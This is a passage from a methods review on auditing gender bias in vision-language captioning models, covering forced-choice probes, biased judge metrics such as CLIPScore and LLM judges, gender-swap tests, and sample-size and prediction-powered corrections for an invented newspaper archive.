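The figure for the vision layers is puzzling because LLaVA-1.5's image encoder processes the picture without the question. Its activations should be the same for both questions, so replacing them should change nothing. In InstructBLIP, the contribution of the vision layers was indeed almost zero when the question named an occupation.

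LALS and this method therefore measure different things:

| | LALS | Activation replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Gender not visible | Gender labelled |
| What changes | Nothing; it reads the image's tokens | The gender word in the question |
| Result | Masculine or feminine lean at each layer | Effect of each layer on the answer |
| Human labels | A check that gender isn't visible | A gender label for each person |

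Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a layer with a large effect is a good place to reduce bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's effect and the change in the bias score. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the score. Weakening the vision layers changed it a lot, but this may be because the model could no longer process images well and answered "no" by default.

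Their statistical estimates of the effect without forced replacement were close to zero. They take this to mean that a model can represent gender information without using it. This is a reason to be cautious about LALS too, although Marin-Llobet and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence that the associations they found influence forced-choice answers. Neither study shows that such associations change an ordinary caption.

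### What a forced guess measures

Forcing a model to guess the person's gender may expose a tendency that neutral wording normally hides, or it may create an answer that no user would otherwise see. The first reading has some support, because all four models leaned the same way and a small change to the prompt can remove the neutral wording, as it did when Xiang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5 a few example captions.

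Some users also ask for a guess. For example, a blind person might ask an assistant whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. This is close to the forced-choice question, except that the assistant could say it can't tell.

However, forced guesses predict captions poorly. LLaVA-1.6 guessed "male" for every construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver and chef, but its open descriptions called 7%, 2%, 80% and 0% of them men, respectively. For hairdressers, its guesses and descriptions leaned toward opposite genders. The other three models' forced guesses would suggest a severe problem in their captions, which almost never mentioned gender.

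Research on text-only models supports the same conclusion. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares contrived bias tests with more realistic writing tasks. The contrived tests were no better than chance at identifying which model would be least biased in realistic long-form writing.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues call the forced choice "a controlled probe" and "not a deployment scenario". They are more concerned about systems that reuse a model's internal vectors, for example to search or rank images. But forced guesses may be misleading there too. A preliminary test took images of florists and preschool teachers whose gender was unclear and found the gendered reference images closest to them. About 70% to 80% of those reference images showed women, although most forced guesses for florists were "male". The reference set was small and showed women mostly indoors and men mostly outdoors, so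 similar settings may explain part of this result.

The second reading is therefore stronger for captions. An audit should base its conclusions on the gender mention rate and masculine share in open descriptions, and report forced guesses separately as a test of what happens when a user insists on an answer. The forced-choice question always named "male" first, which may have favoured that answer, so half the questions should reverse the order. Adding a third option, "can't tell", would show which models guess only because the question does not let them decline.

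## Bias in the models that score captions

Researchers can count gendered words with a word list, but without human reference captions, they usually use another model to judge whether a caption is accurate, flattering or stereotyped. Such models have already affected several results: LIC scores changed with the text encoder, GPT-2 could by itself shift the Gender Score towards men, and a GPT-4 model missed most of the stereotyped words that people had marked. If the scoring model treats men and women differently, researchers can mistake its bias for the captioning model's.

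Researchers use three kinds of judge:

- Image-text matching scores compare the caption with the picture. CLIPScore, a common choice, uses the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two.
- Word lists and text classifiers process only the caption. They count words about crime or competence, for example, or estimate how positive or toxic a sentence is.
- Language models follow a written instruction, such as to rate how stereotyped a description is. Some also receive the picture.

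### When the wrong gender word scores higher

In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIPScore falls when a caption has the wrong gender word. They built PAO-EvalBias, a dataset of 92,049 images of people covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. For each gender and each profession, activity or object, they searched Bing, Google and the photo site Pexels with a phrase such as "a woman who is reading" and retrieved 250 images. Annotators removed the images that didn't match, and the team added others from an earlier bias dataset and from COCO.

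The search phrase doubles as the correct caption, and the wrong caption has the other gender word. For $N$ images $I_i$ of one gender $G$ and one concept $C$, the accuracy of a score $S$ is

$$\text{Acc}_{G,C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(c_i^{\text{right}}, I_i) > S(c_i^{\text{wrong}}, I_i)\right]$$

Qiu and colleagues call a score biased for a concept if its accuracy differs significantly between images of men and images of women. By this definition, CLIPScore was biased for 52% of the professions, 62% of the activities and 51% of the objects they tested. For an image of a male nurse, it gave the caption "a woman who is a nurse" 0.71 and the correct caption 0.67.

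The bias doesn't always follow stereotypes. In the published lists, CLIPScore was more accurate on women for 69 concepts and on men for 32. The first group includes "necklace" and "makeup", but also "soldier", "surgeon" and "gun". CLIPScore may lean towards "woman" in general, or the women in these web images may be easier to recognise.

The share of biased concepts doesn't show how often CLIPScore gives the wrong caption a higher score. With about 220 images of each gender, a concept would count as biased if CLIPScore were right for 98% of the women and 93% of the men, but unbiased if it were right for only 70% of both.

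Qiu and colleagues give no overall rate, but one of their experiments provides a close substitute. The captioning model FIBER named the wrong gender in 6.3% of its captions for PAO-EvalBias. The researchers corrected the gender words with a simple rule and compared the CLIPScores of the original and corrected captions. The original captions scored higher in 53.7% of cases. The published shares add up to 100% without ties, so they presumably cover only captions that the rule changed. If so, CLIPScore did slightly worse than chance at telling a gender error from its correction. CLIPScore would probably do better on ordinary pictures, since FIBER had already failed on these, but an audit most needs a scorer for the pictures that captioning models get wrong.

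Average scores hide the problem. FIBER's original and corrected captions both averaged 66.2. When Xiang and colleagues tested newer models, replacing the example captions in the prompt with others never moved a model's average CLIPScore by more than 0.67 points, even when it shifted the gender gap.

### Training on CLIPScore, and a mixed score

Developers sometimes train captioning models to raise a score, which can pass the score's bias on to the model. To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER further with CLIPScore as the reward. At each step, FIBER generated five captions, and the training gave more weight to those with higher scores. On PAO-EvalBias, FIBER's average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, and its gender error rate rose from 6.3% to 6.8%.

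On COCO, the error rate rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. The paper's text calls this increase significant, but its results table doesn't mark it as significant, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Their width implies a test set of about 2,300 images, so the increase is roughly five captions. The evidence that training on CLIPScore adds gender errors therefore comes mainly from PAO-EvalBias, where the effect was small.

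Qiu and colleagues propose adding the CIDEr score for a set of reference captions $r$:

$$H(c, r, I) = \text{CLIPScore}(c, I) + \text{CIDEr}(c, r)$$

With this mixed score, the share of biased concepts in PAO-EvalBias fell from 55% to zero, but the test guarantees that result. The reference for the male nurse is "a photo of a man who is a nurse", so the caption with "man" always overlaps with it more. CIDEr gives the right caption 7.00 and the wrong one 3.00, a difference almost 100 times as large as CLIPScore's difference in favor of the wrong one.

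The mixed score has an advantage as a general measure of quality. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of captions rated by people, its correlation with the ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.44 for CIDEr. But it needs reference captions, and a hospital that had paid people to write them with the right gender words could check a model's gender words against them directly, without CLIPScore.

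### Rewarding captions that imitate the annotators

Scores based on human captions have the opposite fault. They fall when a caption uses the wrong gender word and the references have the right one, but they also rise when a model describes men and women the way the annotators did. Hirota and colleagues make this criticism in their paper on LIBRA, a debiasing method that rewrites a model's captions.

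In their example, a man is next to an ice cream truck, and all five human captions say that he is "standing". A captioning model wrote "A man standing in front of a white truck", and LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing", which Hirota and colleagues consider equally valid. The scores changed as follows:

| Score | "Standing" | "Posing" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 79.6 | 47.5 |
| METEOR | 43.8 | 33.7 |
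| SPICE | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIPScore | 74.6 | 76.7 |

The first three scores compare the caption with the human captions, so many other harmless substitutions would have lowered them. This penalty becomes a gender bias if annotators choose different words for men and women doing the same thing. COCO's annotators used "posing" more often for women, so a model that copies this habit will tend to score higher than one that doesn't.

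The results for whole test sets fit this explanation but don't prove it. LIBRA lowered CIDEr for six of nine captioning models, while CLIPScore rose for six and never fell by more than 0.6 points. For the captioning model Oscar, CIDEr fell from 119.8 to 113.1 and CLIPScore only from 75.8 to 75.7. However, LIBRA also raised Oscar's gender error rate from 3.0% to 4.6%, so some of the lost overlap came from real mistakes. CLIPScore often misses such mistakes, so people would have to compare the captions with the photographs to determine which part of the loss was harmless.

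### Word lists and text classifiers

Anyone can inspect a word list, but it can be incomplete or produce false matches. If a list lacks "waitress", for example, a caption with that word counts as neutral. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) compares gender word lists written by language models with a list that people had checked. GPT-4.1's lists covered more than 79% of the checked words, and Llama 3.3's covered less than 54%.

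Word matches can also mislead. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* notes that a crime-related word in a caption may only repeat text visible in the image, or have a second, harmless meaning. Sentiment classifiers, meanwhile, are affected by caption length. In the same study, generated captions scored as much more positive than the original alt text, partly because they were longer and had more room for positive words. If a captioning model writes longer captions for women, a classifier could score them as more positive because of their length, and this could be mistaken for a more positive attitude to women.

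Different classifiers can also give conflicting results on the same text. *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay et al., 2024) tested chat models on about 500 pairs of provocative prompts that differed only in gender. On average, Llama 2 70B's answers to the prompts about women scored slightly higher than its answers to those about men for both toxicity (0.081 against 0.076) and positivity (0.864 against 0.850).

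### How well language models agree with people

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the gender bias of each answer from 0 to 5. For a sample of about 100 prompt pairs per model, people decided whether the two answers conveyed different ideas. The gaps below are average differences between the two answers in a pair:

| Chat model | People found the answers different (%) | GPT-4o gap | Sentiment gap |
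|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1 | 0.69 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.2 | 0.67 | 0.183 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| Mixtral | 9.3 | 0.59 | 0.246 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.1 | 0.56 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.203 |

GPT-4o ranked the models as people did, apart from one tie, while the sentiment classifier's ranking was unrelated to the human one. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but the comparison covered only six models and did not include captions. The human ratings were also a weak standard for single answers, because agreement on bias, stereotypes and tone was barely above chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.20).

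People agree more when the task is clearer. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), crowd workers who had passed a set of test questions labelled documents as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.575. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, asked narrower questions about stories that models had written from a picture and a prompt. Each story had one man and one woman, and four people decided who had the higher status, who was the main character and whether each character had both strengths and weaknesses. Their kappa was 0.68 to 0.71.

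Two language models answered the same questions, and their answers agreed fairly well with the human majority, with kappa from 0.51 to 0.78. On status, GLM-4-9B matched people in 82% of the stories and Mistral-Small-24B in 86%. The two judges' answers differed on the direction of the bias for two of the six models tested. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 2.95 with GLM as judge, which means it gave men the higher status slightly more often, but −3.51 with Mistral, a similar lean towards women. A judge that is wrong in one case out of six can easily reverse a three-point difference if its mistakes favour one gender.

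Models can agree and still be wrong, as with machine-made gender labels. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people and two vision-language models rated stereotypes in generated images. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 across race, gender, profession and age combined. But one image, designed to contradict a stereotype, showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies. People gave it an average rating of 0.42, while both models gave it 4.00.

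### Judges that rate their own captions

An audit may use the same model to write captions and to judge them. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images and then score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. Because a model may give its own captions high scores simply because they are good, Koyama and colleagues compared those scores with other judges' scores for the same captions, adjusting for how generous each judge was.

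Each of the 12 models scored its own captions higher, on average, than the other judges did, with or without human references. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own captions, which described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges scored it below average. Some models also favoured captions from related models. For example, LLaVA-1.5 gave high scores to two later LLaVA models.

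Koyama and colleagues reduced models' bias toward their own captions by combining five judges. GPT-4o scored its own captions 1.08 standard deviations above the average judge's score, while the combined score was only 0.23 above that average. They didn't test for gender bias, but a model that describes a female mechanic as a man may well accept that description when it acts as the judge.

### Swapping only the gender word

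Before relying on a judge model, a researcher can measure its bias by swapping the gender word in captions with known answers. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, ran a similar check on GPT-4o, which had compared persuasive messages addressed to men and to women on 19 qualities, such as warmth and directness. They replaced the gendered words in one model's messages with neutral ones and repeated the comparison. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.99. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the 19 qualities stayed in nearly the same order. If the gendered words had shifted all 19 results by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect.

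Whether a verdict should change after a swap depends on the question. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) states the general rule that a reliable judge's score should fall when a change damages the meaning and stay about the same when it is harmless.

When the judge scores whether a caption fits the photograph, swapping the gender word makes a correct caption wrong, so the score should fall. For the woman in the garage, the judge would score "A woman repairing a motorcycle" and the same sentence with "man". The researcher counts how often the wrong version scores at least as high, separately for men and women and for expected and unexpected settings. If that happens for 4% of women in kitchens but 20% of women in garages, the judge will miss more errors in the settings where captioning models are most likely to make them.

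If the question is about the rest of the sentence, the verdict should stay the same. Suppose a researcher takes 200 captions, half describing skilled work ("repairing a motorcycle") and half not ("posing next to a motorcycle"). Each caption gets a version with "man" and one with "woman", with matching pronouns. The judge sees one version at a time, without the picture, and answers whether the person is doing skilled work:

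| Answer for "man" | Answer for "woman" | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88 |
| No | No | 92 |
| Yes | No | 16 |
| No | Yes | 4 |

The judge's verdict changes in 20 of the 200 pairs, or 10%. In 16 of those 20, it answers "yes" only for the caption with "man", and in the other 4 only for the caption with "woman". If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. Across all the pairs, the judge answers "yes" for 52% of the captions with "man" and 46% of those with "woman", so an audit that used it could report a gap of six percentage points for a captioning model that describes men and women identically.

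The judge should also score some captions twice without any change, as a control for random variation. The known answers are necessary too, because a judge that always answers "yes" would never change its verdict but would be wrong about half the captions. "Is this caption stereotyped?" is a poor question for this test because changing the gender can change the correct answer. For example, "A woman posing next to a motorcycle" fits a stereotype that the version with "man" doesn't.

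If a judge fails the skilled-work test, the researcher can hide the gender words in the captions before the judge scores them, as LIC does. The researcher can't do this when testing whether the gender word itself is right.

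## Sample sizes and human checks for an audit of unlabelled images

Suppose a newspaper wants a captioning model to describe its archive of 100,000 photographs, which have no captions or gender labels, and an editor asks whether the model is biased. The archive and the results below are invented, but the calculations apply to any unlabelled collection.

The editor's question is too vague to audit, because it could mean at least three things, and each needs a different measurement:

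| Question | Measurement | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the wrong gender word? | Gender error rate for men and for women | The perceived gender of the person |
| Does it describe men and women differently? | How often captions misdescribe what the person is doing, for each gender | What the person is doing, and their perceived gender |
| Does it guess when gender is unclear? | Gender mention rate and masculine share | Whether the person's gender is visible |

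The wrong gender word is the hardest of these to measure precisely, because newer models rarely get it wrong.

### How many photographs the audit needs

A sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose the model's error rate is 1.5% on men and 2.5% on women. The usual standard is a test that reports a gap only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level) and finds a gap of this size 80% of the time (80% power). For error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of photographs of each gender is

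$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here $n$ = 7.84 × 0.03915 / 0.0001, or about 3,070. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the same kind of calculation.

With the 1,065 COCO images of each gender that Xiang and colleagues used, a researcher would detect this gap only about 38% of the time. On their 119 DCI images of each gender, the model would make about two errors on men and three on women, and an exact test would detect the gap about 2% of the time. Smaller samples are enough when one error rate is close to zero, so Idefics3's bias on COCO was still clear, with one error on men and 19 on women.

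If the archive has few photographs of women, extra photographs of men are a poor substitute. With 2,000 photographs of women, the researcher would need about 26,000 of men for the same power, and with 1,900, no number of photographs of men would be enough.

The formula also assumes the photographs are independent, but a news archive may hold many frames of one event. If a model calls a goalkeeper a man in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to adjust for such groups and finds that in one language test the correct standard error was three times the naive one. With four photographs per event and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the audit would need 1.9 times as many photographs, or about 5,830 of each gender. Keeping one photograph per event avoids the problem.

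### Correcting the machine with a checked sample

Suppose a detector finds 40,000 distinct photographs that each show one person, large enough to label. A machine labels each person's gender, and a word list identifies the gender word in each caption. For simplicity, assume every caption names a gender. The caption conflicts with the machine label in 2,350 photographs, or 5.875%.

That figure isn't the gender error rate, because some labels are wrong and others share the caption's mistake.

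Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to correct such a figure with a small sample that people have checked. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the caption of photograph $i$ conflicts with the machine label, and $y_i$ be 1 if people find that the caption has the wrong gender. With $N$ photographs in all and $n$ checked, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{checked}} (y_i - f_i)$$

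This is the machine's result on all the photographs plus the average human-minus-machine difference on the checked ones. When the checked and unchecked photographs are separate samples from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. If the question concerns only this archive, the second term disappears, because the machine has already processed every photograph in it.

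Suppose people check 4,000 photographs chosen at random. In 235 of them, the caption conflicts with the machine label, and people judge the caption wrong in 63 and right in 172. In the other 3,765, they find 12 wrong captions that the machine missed. The average difference between the human and machine judgements is (12 − 172) / 4,000, or −4.0 points, so the corrected error rate is 5.875 − 4.0 = 1.875%. The variance of the differences is 0.0444, which gives an interval of ±0.65 points, from about 1.2% to 2.5%.

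The correction removes the machine's bias, but here it gives a less precise estimate than the human answers alone. People found 75 wrong captions among the 4,000, which is also 1.875%, with an interval of only ±0.42 points. The machine adds noise because it disagrees with people on 4.6% of the photographs, more than twice the error rate the audit is meant to measure.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the machine's answers a weight $\lambda$:

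$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda \, (\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}})$$

Setting $\lambda$ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting $\lambda$ = 0 uses only the human answers. The best value here is about 0.26, which narrows the interval to ±0.37 points.

How much the machine helps depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its answers and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human answers that the combined data are worth:

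$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 (1 - n/N)}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.21, so 4,000 checked photographs have an effective sample size of about 4,900. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. By that standard, a gender labeller that is right 95% of the time is barely useful for measuring errors this rare.

A machine judge saves people more work when the outcome is common, as in the question about different descriptions. Suppose captions misdescribe what the person is doing for 10% of men and 12% of women. Detecting that difference from human answers alone would take about 3,830 photographs of each gender. With a machine judge whose $\rho^2$ is 0.6, people would need to check roughly 1,800 photographs of women and 1,700 of men.

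### When the correction holds

The correction does not depend on the machine being accurate, but the photographs to check must be chosen at random. If an editor picks interesting ones or skips blurred ones, the average difference can be wrong for the rest of the archive. The researcher must also finalise the labeller, prompts and word lists before anyone looks at the checked photographs. Arawjo compares adjusting a prompt after seeing disagreements to p-hacking, because the machine then looks more accurate on the checked photographs than it is elsewhere.

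A useful interval also requires a sample with enough cases of the outcome being counted. Arawjo advises checking at least 30 items per group and never fewer than 15, which may be enough for a common outcome. But at an error rate of 2%, a sample of 30 photographs will contain no errors more than half the time.

The correction is needed even when the machine and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no answers, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, when the target was 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a judge was substantially biased, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value, while corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time.

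An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen formula, adjusts the machine's total using its known error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of captions that the judge marks as wrong, $q_1$ is the share of wrong captions it marks as wrong, and $q_0$ is the share of right captions it marks as right. If the judge marks 7% of captions as wrong, with $q_1$ = 0.90 and $q_0$ = 0.95, the corrected error rate is 2.4%. If $q_0$ is really 0.94, the corrected rate is 1.2%, so when errors are this rare, a one-point mistake in $q_0$ roughly halves the estimate.

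Researchers who use this formula should measure the judge separately for each model they test, because its accuracy can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions, where one judge was much better at grading one model's answers than another's. Sharing a correction between the two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. If the newspaper compares two captioning models, it can reuse people's answers about who is in each photograph, but any judge that reads the captions needs new human checks for each model.

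### When the gender of most people is inferred

The 1.875% is an overall rate, but measuring the gender gap requires separate rates for men and women. The size of each group is also uncertain, because most of the archive has only machine labels. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combined a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one and roughly halved the variance in two medical audits. However, their method assumes that everyone's group is known, which isn't true of the archive.

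Researchers who study lending have the same difficulty, since US lenders often can't ask applicants about race. One approach is to assign each person to their most likely group. In an invented example, *Fairness Under Unawareness* shows this turning a true difference of 40 percentage points in loan approval rates into one of 100. In other cases it can hide a difference, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes.

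Another approach keeps the probabilities. If a classifier gives someone a 70% chance of being a woman, the person counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. The rate for women is then

$$\hat\mu(\text{woman}) = \frac{\sum_i P_i(\text{woman}) \, y_i}{\sum_i P_i(\text{woman})}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the caption has the feature being counted. This works only if, among people with the same probability, captions treat men and women alike. Suppose 1,000 people are seen from behind, half of them women, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. The captioning model picks up a cue that the classifier misses, and describes 30% of the women and 10% of the men as posing. The weighted rate is 20% for both, so the bias disappears from the result.

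More unlabelled photographs would not help. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that many common measures of disparity can't be determined when outcomes and groups are recorded in separate datasets, even very large ones. The newspaper therefore can't rely only on a labeller's accuracy on another collection. It needs people to judge gender in the same photographs whose captions the audit scores.

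They can then estimate how many men and women are in the whole archive, and how many of each have wrong captions. Dividing the second number by the first gives the error rate for each gender without relying on the machine's groups.

### Checking likely errors more heavily

A random sample wastes effort on rare errors, since about 98 of every 100 captions that people check will be right. The conflicts between captions and machine labels are a better place to look, and there are only 2,350 of them, so people can check them all. They also check a random tenth of the remaining photographs, where each error they find stands for ten:

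| Photographs | Checked | Men | Men with wrong caption | Women | Women with wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,350 with a conflict | 2,350 | 1,300 | 335 | 1,050 | 295 |
| 37,650 without a conflict | 3,765 | 2,370 | 4 | 1,395 | 8 |
| Estimate for all 40,000 | 6,115 | 25,000 | 375 | 15,000 | 375 |

The error rate is 375 / 25,000 = 1.5% for men and 375 / 15,000 = 2.5% for women, a gender gap of −1.0 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to −0.6. Checking 6,115 randomly chosen photographs would have given a wider interval, from about −1.7 to −0.3. The narrower interval is approximate because much of its width comes from 12 photographs.

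The machine labels alone would have put the error rates at 4.4% and 8.3%, a gap of −3.9 points. Checking only the conflicts would have erred in the opposite direction, giving a gap of −0.6 points, because only the check of the random tenth can find people whom both the labeller and the captioning model got wrong.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, develop a more flexible version. They divide the items into groups, choose likely errors more often within each group, and weight every checked item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, the estimate from 100 labels was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, measured by squared error. For a credit model that was wrong 19% of the time, the estimate from 500 labels was only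 1.4 times as efficient. If the guesses about which items are errors are poor, the method helps little or even makes the estimate worse. Every photograph needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for errors in photographs that could never be checked.

People also miss rare cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when only 10% of blood cell images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority of seven answers raised the miss rate, because most people were wrong about the same images. Checkers who read 100 captions to find two errors could easily miss them in the same way. It is safer to hide the caption, crop the photograph to the person and ask checkers whether they see a man, see a woman or can't tell. Neither "man" nor "woman" is a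 rare answer, and a program can compare the answers with the captions afterwards.

### Groups too small to measure

Suppose the archive has 60 photographs of female firefighters. If people check all 60 captions and find no gender errors, they know that the model made none on these photographs. For future photographs of female firefighters, however, this result rules out only error rates above about 5%, because the upper 95% limit with no errors in $n$ cases is roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such photographs with no errors, and no statistical correction can make up for having only 60.

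The detector may also miss some people, and the audit does not cover them or anyone too small to label. It would be worth checking a few hundred of the rejected photographs to see who was left out.

If people confirm that gender isn't visible in 1,000 photographs and the model names a gender in 200 of them, the masculine share of those 200 guesses will have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is enough to detect a strong lean towards "man", but not a slight one.

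### Human work and legal limits

The estimates below assume three people per photograph, ten seconds to judge gender and twenty to judge what someone is doing:

| Task | Photographs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the person's gender | 6,115 | 51 |
| Confirm that gender isn't visible | 1,000 | 8 |
| Judge whether the caption misdescribes what the person is doing | 3,500 | 58 |

The total is about 118 hours, or $1,180 at the $10 an hour that COCO's crowd workers received. The audit doesn't require anyone to write captions or outline objects. The estimate leaves out the time needed to write the instructions, test the word lists and settle unclear cases.

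The audit assigns a gender to tens of thousands of people who never stated theirs, and some of those labels will be wrong. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which infers gender in photographs of celebrities, recommends inferring gender only if the information is already lawfully held, or if the inference is used only to audit one's own system and never affects decisions about individuals. It advises against inferring labels that someone would store or disclose, and warns that laws on sensitive personal data may forbid even accurate inference. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* considers giving access to its gender labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical concerns.

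The cautious course for the newspaper is to take legal advice before labelling anyone, publish only totals, and delete the individual machine labels after the audit. Because the labels would be gone, it would have to run the labeller again to audit the next captioning model.
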